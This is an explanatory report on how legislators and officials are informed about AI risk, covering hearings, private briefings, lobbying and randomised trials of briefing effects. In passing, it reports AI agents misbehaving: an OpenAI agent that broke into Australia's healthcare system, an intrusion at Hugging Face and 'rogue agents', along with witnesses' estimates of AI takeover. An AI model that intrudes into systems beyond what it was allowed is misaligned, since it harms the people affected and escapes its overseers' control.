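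| Expert report | Nothing | Officials and anyone else | The report | Setting out the evidence and the disagreements |

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In Congress, the majority party controls its use. Defying a subpoena is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Steve Bannon spent four months in prison in 2024 for ignoring one from a House committee. From January 2027, Democrats will run the committees while President Trump's appointees run the Justice Department, so an AI company that ignored a subpoena might face only a slow civil lawsuit. A letter from one senator is weaker still. Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI to demand details of the Hugging Face intrusion and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP, but OpenAI had no legal duty to reply.

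The public record of a hearing is often more useful than the session itself. Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee, and two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Anyone can compare the two transcripts and ask him what changed.

Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, twice in the first week of December 2026. House committee leaders spent nearly 12 hours with him, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*, apparently in private. The Senate Banking Committee questioned him publicly two days later. A 12-hour interview suits detailed questions about which chips went where, whereas a senator at a public hearing typically gets about five minutes. AP reported that Huang did little to ease legislators' concerns on either occasion.

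A parliamentary inquiry takes longer and produces more. The House of Commons science committee opened one on the governance of AI in October 2022, took written and oral evidence, and published an interim report in August 2023. The report listed twelve challenges, including the possibility that AI might threaten human existence, and urged ministers to introduce an AI bill in the next session of Parliament. By convention a British government replies to such a report within about two months, so ministers cannot ignore it, but they can reject its recommendations. The government's programme for the next session, announced in November 2023, did not include an AI bill of the kind the committee had urged.

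### The Capitol briefing of 16 September

Sanders invited his fellow senators to a private one-hour briefing, telling them Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions", as Curi reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026). The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion.

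According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), no AI company was due to speak. The senators therefore avoided a sales pitch, but they probably also heard nobody argue that the danger was exaggerated, since Hinton and Tegmark both wanted AI development to slow down. Whoever convenes a session strongly influences what people discuss there. When Tegmark tried to raise superintelligence at one of the Senate's forums in 2023, another speaker advised against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

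Sanders had presented the briefing as bipartisan, but according to a Greek article that relied on NBC News (Fourlis, 2026), John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats at the time, so even with every Democrat in favour, a bill would have needed 13 Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate.

By that account, the absentees included the two Republicans who mattered most. Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that no other bill had a chance before 2027. Briefing those two senators might have achieved more than briefing a roomful of Democrats.

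A different host might have drawn more Republicans. In July 2023, about 70 senators attended a classified briefing on AI by Pentagon, intelligence and White House officials, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. The comparison is imperfect, because secret information attracts people and AI divided the parties less in 2023. But Sanders was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, and a Republican who came to hear his experts risked appearing to support it.

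Two days before Sanders's event, Chuck Schumer demanded another classified briefing for the whole Senate, on tests of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, preferred that Congress meet with the heads of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The three politicians wanted briefings from different experts. Company heads know the most about their models but also have the most to lose from regulation. Officials can share intelligence but work for a president who has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

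The briefing reached far more people through the press than in the room. Asked how long legislators had to act, Hinton said "maybe a year, but not much more than a year", NDTV Profit reported. He told reporters that AI was already designing better AI, and he called the Hugging Face intrusion a "little Chernobyl". The speakers weren't under oath and nobody took minutes, so outsiders can't check what evidence Hinton offered for the one-year estimate or whether any senator questioned it.

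Sanders said that members of Congress felt a growing urgency, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, but Congress did little that reflected this. That week a Republican senator tried to pass a kill-switch bill by a fast procedure that a single objection can stop, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected because he worried about innovation. Hinton told CNN that a kill switch would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

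A week after the briefing, Sanders unveiled his own bill, which would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). But he had announced the planned ban on 3 September, before Coxon's resignation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The House kill-switch bill and the FRONTIER Act both date from July. The briefing may have increased support for these bills, but it did not produce them.

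A private briefing has a better chance of changing a vote when a legislator is undecided and has said what would settle the matter. In June 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican who had voted to end military operations against Iran, said he would not change his vote until somebody briefed him on the war. Vice-President JD Vance and the envoy Steve Witkoff briefed him within hours. Cassidy said he was "reassured" and voted with the administration, which won by 50 votes to 47, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate blocks effort to advance war powers resolution* (2026). President Trump had berated him at a meeting the same day, so he may have used the briefing partly as a dignified way to give in. He was also relying for information on two men who wanted his vote. Sanders's speakers had a harder task, because no vote on AI was imminent and most of their audience probably agreed with them already.

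### The New York City Council hearing of 5 October

The New York hearing was public and much longer, with 14 planned panels and dozens of speakers, according to Dugan of the Wall Street Journal. Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that all 51 council members sat as a single committee for the first time since 2022 to question witnesses and consider ten bills on AI. The city's charter allows council committees to compel witnesses and examine them under oath.

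Coxon came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave evidence by video under subpoena. A subpoena can help even a willing witness, because a former employer cannot easily punish someone for testimony the law required. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and Julie Menin, the council's speaker, planned to go to court. Litigation can take months, so a company that doesn't mind bad publicity can avoid answering questions while they are still news.

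OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent staff. Menin asked each of them to put a number on the worst-case risk, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", according to an AP report carried by KSAT.

Dwyer's answer was more serious than Menin acknowledged, but OpenAI still needs a number. If a 1% chance is unacceptable, OpenAI has to know that the chance is lower than that, which requires some kind of estimate. A company could reasonably object that no reliable method for estimating the chance exists, but then it also cannot show that it meets its own standard.

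The exchange was still useful because Dwyer also said that developers should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. That is a public commitment, so legislators can now ask to see the case for each new model and compare it with what others at the company believe, including board member Paul Christiano, whose estimate Sanders later quoted in the Senate.

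Of the former employees, Coxon thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of a takeover at "roughly one in three". Council members had no good way to test either estimate in a few minutes of questions.

Hearings are better at collecting facts that a witness saw and that others can confirm or deny. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Turner said he sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon. By his account, Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Google has documents that would disprove this account if it is wrong.

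But companies choose whom they send, and they tend to send people who cannot answer the most awkward questions. Council members asked about researchers whom OpenAI had fired, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said she had not taken part in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason. The council would probably have learned more by subpoenaing the relevant emails or the manager who made the decision.

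An unhelpful answer at a hearing can become useful years later. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee, under oath, that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal documents soon suggested that their companies knew otherwise. Prosecutors never brought perjury charges, and Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009. But the testimony badly damaged the companies' reputation while states and smokers were suing them. Several AI companies, by contrast, openly admit the danger, so their statements about what they are doing to reduce it are the ones to watch.

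### What a city can do about AI

The ten bills were still under consideration when the hearing ended. A bill needs 26 votes to pass the council and 34 to override a mayoral veto. The proposals included disclosure of information about AI tools, third-party approval for AI systems in the city, a city-run kill switch, and a share of any fines to go to whistleblowers who report violations.

New York City has little authority over most of this. It can decide how its schools use AI, but a municipal kill switch could hardly stop agents running on servers in Texas. State and federal law can also override a city's rules. California's SB 53, for example, bars cities there from adopting new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

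Menin said the bills could become a national model. California state senator Jerry McNerney has made a similar argument for state laws. He says training a frontier model costs so much that companies will follow the strictest standard rather than build a separate version for each jurisdiction (El Cronista). His argument holds for rules about how companies train their models, but it is weaker for rules about use, because a company can comply by switching off a feature in one city.

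The whistleblower bill may suit a city better than the kill switch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have large offices in New York, according to Dugan, so some of the employees the bill would protect work there. Information from them would also help state and federal investigators, who have more power than the city to act on it.

### Who chooses the witnesses

A committee's chair largely decides who testifies, which can set the tone of a hearing before it begins. Congress held four hearings on AI in a single week of September 2025. At one of them, on whether federal law should override state AI rules, all three witnesses chosen by Republicans argued that it should, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). Legis1 described a 2026 Senate hearing at which most witnesses supported the Trump administration's preference for deregulation. One of them represented 80 technology companies. The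 minority party can usually invite a witness too, but a legislator who hears three witnesses on one side and one on the other may get a false idea of how experts divide.

New York's council chose differently and still did not get a neutral panel. The companies had products to defend, and the former employees, though they had no shares to protect, had staked their reputations on the warning. If the council had called METR's investigators to go through the records of the Hugging Face intrusion, it would have heard evidence that both groups had to accept. Sanders did hear from such a person, Cotra, but only in private.

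Legislators also use hearings to perform. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park measured how often members of the US House made political statements at committee hearings, rather than seeking information, between 1997 and 2016. Park found that members who did this more often later won a larger share of the vote. Politicians therefore have a reason to spend five minutes on a rebuke that television will repeat, even if a dull question would reveal more. Menin's "flippant at best" was quotable, but she might have learned more by asking what test result would make OpenAI stop training a model.

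Grandstanding has some value when the obstacle is public indifference, because it attracts attention and few people watch a hearing about evaluation methods. It does more harm once legislators are trying to write a law and need witnesses to admit what they don't know, because an expert whom a senator has humiliated will be more guarded next time.

### When the companies are abroad

An Australian parliamentary hearing took place on 6 October, a few weeks after the prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's healthcare system. According to speakers at a conference during the United Nations General Assembly, independent researchers, rather than OpenAI, discovered the breach (El Cronista). Because the breach affected Australian hospitals, parliament has good reason to ask why OpenAI did not discover it.

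A parliament has limited power to make a foreign AI company answer its questions. Australia's parliament can order people within the country to testify, and contempt is punishable by up to six months in prison for an individual or a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company, which is trivial for a frontier developer. But an executive in San Francisco can decline to attend, as Mark Zuckerberg did in November 2018 when legislators from nine countries met in London to question Facebook. A foreign parliament has more influence when the company wants something from it, such as a government contract or permission to build a data centre.

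King Charles cannot compel anyone, and by convention he stays out of party politics. But on 17 September he brought together Huang, Hassabis, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan at Dumfries House in Scotland. He called for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late", as Gioino reported in *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* (2026). The "existential dangers" he mentioned were of AI falling into the wrong hands, which is misuse rather than loss of control.

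Huang repeated his view that individual companies are responsible for safety, so the meeting produced no agreement on a slowdown. But few executives refuse an invitation from a king, and rivals wary of antitrust lawsuits may find it easier to meet at someone else's request, with a minister present. The meeting drew attention to AI risk among people who do not follow technology news, but a minister who wanted to act would still have needed a bill.

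The UN Security Council could in principle do far more, because its resolutions can bind every member state. It held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, when one of Anthropic's founders spoke. France convened another on 23 September 2026, where Altman and Dario Amodei said that no company or state could manage the risks alone, and both supported international safeguards.

But the United States, China, Russia, France and the UK can each veto a resolution, and Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate AI. American opposition alone could block binding rules. The session still let smaller countries hear the companies' warnings directly rather than through Washington. Those countries could not make Altman or Amodei slow down, but they can cite what the two men said in AI negotiations elsewhere.

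### ControlAI's meetings with legislators

ControlAI's staff ask legislators for individual meetings, where they explain the risk, answer questions, and then ask each legislator to support the group's campaign publicly. García Martínez reported a success rate of one in three, or about 23 of the first 70 legislators. This is ControlAI's own figure, and nobody outside the group can easily verify what happened in the meetings.

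The later total of more than 125 supporters is more reliable because ControlAI publishes their names, so anyone can check with them. It is a considerable achievement for a small group. But the two houses of Parliament have roughly 1,500 members, and some of the supporters sit in the devolved legislatures, so fewer than one in ten of Parliament's members has signed.

At 45 minutes each, 70 briefings take about 53 hours, less than two working weeks for one campaigner. They suited the ignorance that García Martínez described, because a legislator alone with a campaigner can ask what an AI agent is without looking foolish. Most legislators will never read a technical report, and few would have travelled to a summit.

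The success rate is a weaker measure of how persuasive the argument is. Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email, and they hear only one side. Supporting a statement also commits them to little. A Labour member may sign and then vote with a Labour government that has no plans for a law.

ControlAI's list of supporters has grown more than British policy has changed. Andy Burnham's call for a global pact and Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence both fit ControlAI's aims, but Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents also added pressure for such measures, so it is hard to know how much the meetings contributed. A better measure of ControlAI's influence would be what its supporters do after signing, such as tabling amendments or questioning ministers, and whether they keep doing it when AI is out of the news.

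ControlAI has also taken its campaign to North America. The British results may not carry over to Congress, where members have many more staff than MPs do and often send them to such meetings in their place. AI companies also lobby members of Congress far more heavily.

### The International AI Safety Report

An expert report reaches officials who did not attend a hearing or briefing. The *International AI Safety Report* sets out where its contributors disagree as well as where they agree. An official in a small country with no AI institute can use it to check what a company or a campaigner says. A legislator preparing for a hearing can use it to find questions to ask.

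The report does not recommend particular policies. This makes it easier for governments with opposite views on regulation to accept it as a description of the evidence, but it also lets them praise the report without acting on it. Governments approve the summary of each major UN climate report line by line. This is slow and tends to soften the wording, but it makes it hard for a government to later disown a sentence its own delegates accepted. Governments do not approve the wording of the AI report, so they can distance themselves from it more easily.

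The International AI Safety Report also goes out of date quickly. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, and Bengio's team published two short updates in between because a yearly report was not frequent enough. When New York's council members questioned the companies in October, the second edition contained a good deal about how researchers test AI agents, but nothing about the intrusion at Hugging Face.

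## Does informing officials change what they decide?

Giving officials information has changed what they did in some randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who receives it. The clearest results concern tax letters in Brazil and veterans' bills in an American state, both much easier subjects than AI risk. Tests involving AI have measured smaller things, such as whether legislators' offices engaged with an email or how worried members of the public said they were.

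ControlAI's success rate does not show how many lawmakers would have supported its campaign without a meeting. A trial can show this by comparing people who were offered a briefing with similar people who were not.

### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) ran a trial at a 2016 convention for Brazilian mayors about to start a new term. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session, the same length as ControlAI's briefings. A local instructor explained the results of earlier trials of letters reminding people to pay their taxes, took questions and handed out a short summary. The other 937 mayors were not invited.

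About 38% of the invited mayors came. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which group a town belonged to phoned mayors and tax officials to ask whether the town sent reminders. Those who attended were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, so comparing the two would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and attributed the whole difference to the session:

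*effect of attending = difference in use of the letters ÷ difference in attendance*

Among uninvited towns, 31.7% used reminders. Attending raised the chance that a town used them by 10.3 percentage points. Inviting towns, whether or not they attended, raised it by about 4 points. The estimate for attending has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

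The session also made officials' estimates of the letters' benefit more accurate. The instructor had given 12% as the typical benefit, and more than a year later attendance had cut the error in officials' estimates by about a fifth. Tax officials who had not attended became more accurate too, presumably because their mayors passed the information on. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that the session worked by reminding mayors about tax collection, or that a simple recommendation without evidence would have worked as well.

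In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, participants were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. Most moved their estimates towards the result, but about a quarter did not change them.

### Legislators and veterans' bills

A mayor can order reminder letters, but a legislator has only one vote among many, so trials with legislators measure individual support for a bill rather than the resulting policy. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) reported an experiment on briefings, with 76 members of a state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. Zelizer gave the briefings himself while working for a caucus of legislators interested in veterans' issues, as he explained in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

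Each legislator received a one-to-one briefing on four of the bills, chosen at random. The briefing covered the problem each bill addressed, the cost and the change in the law, but did not recommend how to vote. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2. This is stronger evidence than the Brazilian result, partly because it compares the same legislator's decisions on bills with and without a briefing.

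The briefings seem to have reduced support for one bill, which had a serious drafting error. Legislators who had heard about the error were about 17 points less likely to vote for the bill than the others, 93% of whom voted for it. This is weak evidence, because Zelizer singled out the bill after seeing the results. The sponsor had also corrected the error before the vote, so the briefed legislators may have been acting on old information.

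The briefings had the most effect on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills, and little or none on those who rarely did. They seem to have helped legislators act on their existing inclinations rather than persuading opponents. In a separate trial, however, a caucus of new members from both parties discussed randomly chosen bills, and support for a bill rose most among members of the party that had not sponsored it. For an AI bill that needs votes from both parties, a discussion that Republicans and Democrats organise together may be more promising than private meetings.

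Legislators also respond to information about their voters. In 2008 researchers polled 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote with local opinion.

### Who provides the information

The same facts can have different effects depending on who presents them. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) studied 81 legislators in the same southern state the year after the veterans' trial. A legislative staffer briefed some of them, and a citizen advocate who was a disabled veteran gave others the same information. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 points. The advocate had no detectable effect, although he knew the legislature well and met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list.

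In three further trials in a northern state, lobbyists emailed about 200 legislators information on college funding. Camp and colleagues counted how many tweeted their support and again found no effect. Emails and tweets make a poor test, since many legislators may never have read the message, but the advocate's meetings did not have this problem.

ControlAI's campaigners are more like the advocate than the staffer. If the result carries over, a legislator would take a briefing on loss of control more seriously from the Congressional Research Service, which works for members of both parties, than from a group promoting a bill. But the advocate's list had only 24 legislators, so the contrast might be partly due to chance.

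Congressional committees choose the witnesses for their hearings. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, uses records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. It found that the amount of analytical information, meaning claims about how a policy would work rather than personal stories or opinions, varies by type of witness. Mclaren's summary, *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, reports that partisan incentives were the most important influence on whether members sought out experts. *Hearings on the Hill*, also by Ban, Park and You, adds that close competition for control of government shapes what legislators choose to learn.

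This research describes who gets to testify, but it cannot show whether testimony changes votes. A chair who wants a bill to pass will invite people who support it, so supportive testimony and a favourable vote will often go together even if nobody changes their mind. The new Democratic chairs could call many more AI safety researchers in 2027 without being any more open to persuasion than the Republicans they replace.

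### How officials interpret evidence

Officials may accept new evidence but misjudge how much it should change their minds. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 people, mostly at development bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, such as government programme officers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants were asked how much a programme would raise school enrolment and how sure they were of their estimate. They then saw hypothetical study results and answered both questions again.

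Someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would revise the estimate like this:

*new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)*

*k = old variance ÷ (old variance + study variance)*

Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points and a study reports 4. If the official's estimate and the study are equally uncertain, *k* is a half and the new estimate is 3. If the study has four times the variance of the official's estimate, *k* is a fifth and the new estimate is 2.4. Participants paid too little attention to this difference in precision, and responded more to results that exceeded their expectations than to results that fell short. These two biases could lead them to expect almost 10% more from a programme than the formula would justify, with a margin of error 31% too narrow.

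Hjort and colleagues did not find this bias among the Brazilian officials. Officials who had it would respond too little to a warning about AI, which is bad news, and too much to a report that safeguards work. Party loyalty may also matter less than people fear. In a national survey for *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) found that American state and local policymakers moved their views towards expert findings whether or not the findings suited their party.

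Neglecting precision is a particular problem for AI risk because the estimates are so uncertain. An official who hears that the chance of catastrophe is 10% may treat the figure as a measurement, like the failure rate of a bridge. Vivalt and Coville found that people judged precision better when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. But a large survey of AI researchers gives a precise measure only of their opinions about the danger, so a briefer would also have to explain how much the researchers disagree and why.

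### Experiments on AI messages

The largest trial with legislators on AI measured their attention rather than their decisions. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. The story raised engagement by 34% and the expert information by 28%, compared with the plain description. Legislators engaged equally with ethical and economic arguments.

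Those are relative increases, so if 10 offices in 100 had responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. The trial covered AI policy in general, and an office that engages with an email has not agreed to anything. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy, so the same emails might attract less interest now that AI is a familiar subject.

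Other studies of AI messages have tested only members of the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in the US and the UK. The total sample was 10,800, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

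This counts against the academics' "distraction argument" as a claim about public concern, but it does not settle whether AI risk takes money or committee time from present harms. A person can easily worry about both, but discussing superintelligence leaves a committee less time for biased hiring software.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not kept people mobilised for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. After testing messages on 1,063 members of the public, they recommend talking about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a message can raise concern without moving anybody to act. But campaigners who follow the advice may win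 support for retraining workers rather than for keeping AI under control.

### What carries over to AI risk

The trials suggest that officials are willing to learn and sometimes act on what they learn, but they provide less evidence about costly or disputed policies. The table compares the policies in the two main trials with one of the larger requests about AI, that governments license the training of the most capable models.

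| | Tax reminder letters | Veterans' bills | Licences to train frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, and the letters bring in money | Modest, such as $200,000 a year for one bill | High if licensing delays useful products |
| Evidence for the policy | Several randomised trials | Legal and financial research | Expert argument and comparisons with other industries |
| Who can adopt it | The mayor | The state's legislature and governor | Congress and the president, with other countries needed for full effect |
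| Organised opposition | Little | Little, except to the flawed bill | AI companies and well-funded political groups |
| When the benefit shows | Within a tax year or so | Within a few years | Perhaps never, if the licences prevent a disaster |

The legislature in the veterans' trial had no veterans' committee, and none of the 579 lobbyists registered there represented veterans, so a short briefing could supply much of what a member knew about a veterans' bill. Members of Congress hear about AI from companies, campaigners, journalists and one another, so a single briefing would probably have less effect.

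Informing legislators about AI risk would probably improve their knowledge and the questions they ask at hearings, because neither is politically risky. It might also persuade a few sympathetic members to cosponsor a modest bill, such as one requiring companies to report incidents. Votes for a pause in AI development are much less likely, because learning about loss of control does not remove a legislator's fear of losing to China or harming the economy.

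Even if AI briefings worked as well as the veterans' briefings, the effect would be small compared with what it takes to pass a law. Democrats will need four Republican votes to end debate in the new Senate. A rise of 5.4 points among the 44 Republicans would produce about two, and probably fewer, since the veterans' briefings had little effect on legislators who were not already inclined to agree.

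Legislators copy one another. In the veterans' research, sharing an office with a briefed colleague had nearly 80% as much effect as being briefed directly. Briefing one respected Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee might therefore do more than briefing several members who follow that senator's lead.

### A trial that would settle more

American state legislatures are the best place for a larger trial. They have about 7,400 members, far more than Congress, and California has shown that a state can regulate frontier developers. Researchers could invite legislators to a 45-minute briefing on an emerging risk without saying which one. They would then randomly assign those who accepted to a briefing on AI or on another risk, such as the security of the electricity grid. Everyone in the trial would have agreed to a meeting and received the same amount of attention. Legislators assigned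 to the other briefing could have the AI one after the trial.

The trial would have to be large. The number of legislators needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is approximately

*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

where *p₁* is the share who would cosponsor an AI safety bill without the briefing and *p₂* the share who would do so with it. If the briefing raised the share from 10% to 15%, each group would need about 680 legislators. If 38% accepted, as in Brazil, researchers would have to invite about 3,600. A trial that used all 535 members of Congress could reliably detect only a rise to about 18%.

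Researchers should also use the lottery to assign who gives each briefing, so that they can compare legislative staff with campaigners. Every briefing should have the same content, including the arguments of doubters such as Yann LeCun, because a one-sided talk would test persuasion rather than the effect of information. A briefing may also have less effect once legislators know their party's position. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes how AI policy in the states became partisan after an apparently bipartisan start.

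Zelizer (2019) warns in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that positions spread between colleagues. Some legislators in the comparison group would therefore learn about AI indirectly, which would make the briefing look less effective than it was. Researchers could measure this problem by briefing a quarter of the participants in some legislatures and three-quarters in others, then checking whether legislators without a briefing behaved differently where more of their colleagues had one. This would require more participants than the simple calculation suggests.

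The researchers should follow every official in the study for about two years, recording what each one knows about AI risk, asks at hearings, sponsors as bills or amendments, and votes for or against. Independent specialists should rate the quality of the AI bills under consideration before the briefings begin, because more support for a bill is not always a better result, as the flawed veterans' bill showed.

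If briefed and unbriefed legislators both cosponsored at a 10% rate, a trial of this size would rule out an effect larger than about 3 percentage points, which would be strong evidence against spending much on briefings. It would be just as discouraging if briefed legislators knew more about AI risk two years later but sponsored and voted exactly as the others did. That would mean ignorance was not holding them back, and campaigners would do better to reduce the cost of their proposals or persuade voters. If support rose as much for badly drafted bills as for good ones, the briefings would have made legislators more willing to support AI bills but no better at judging them.
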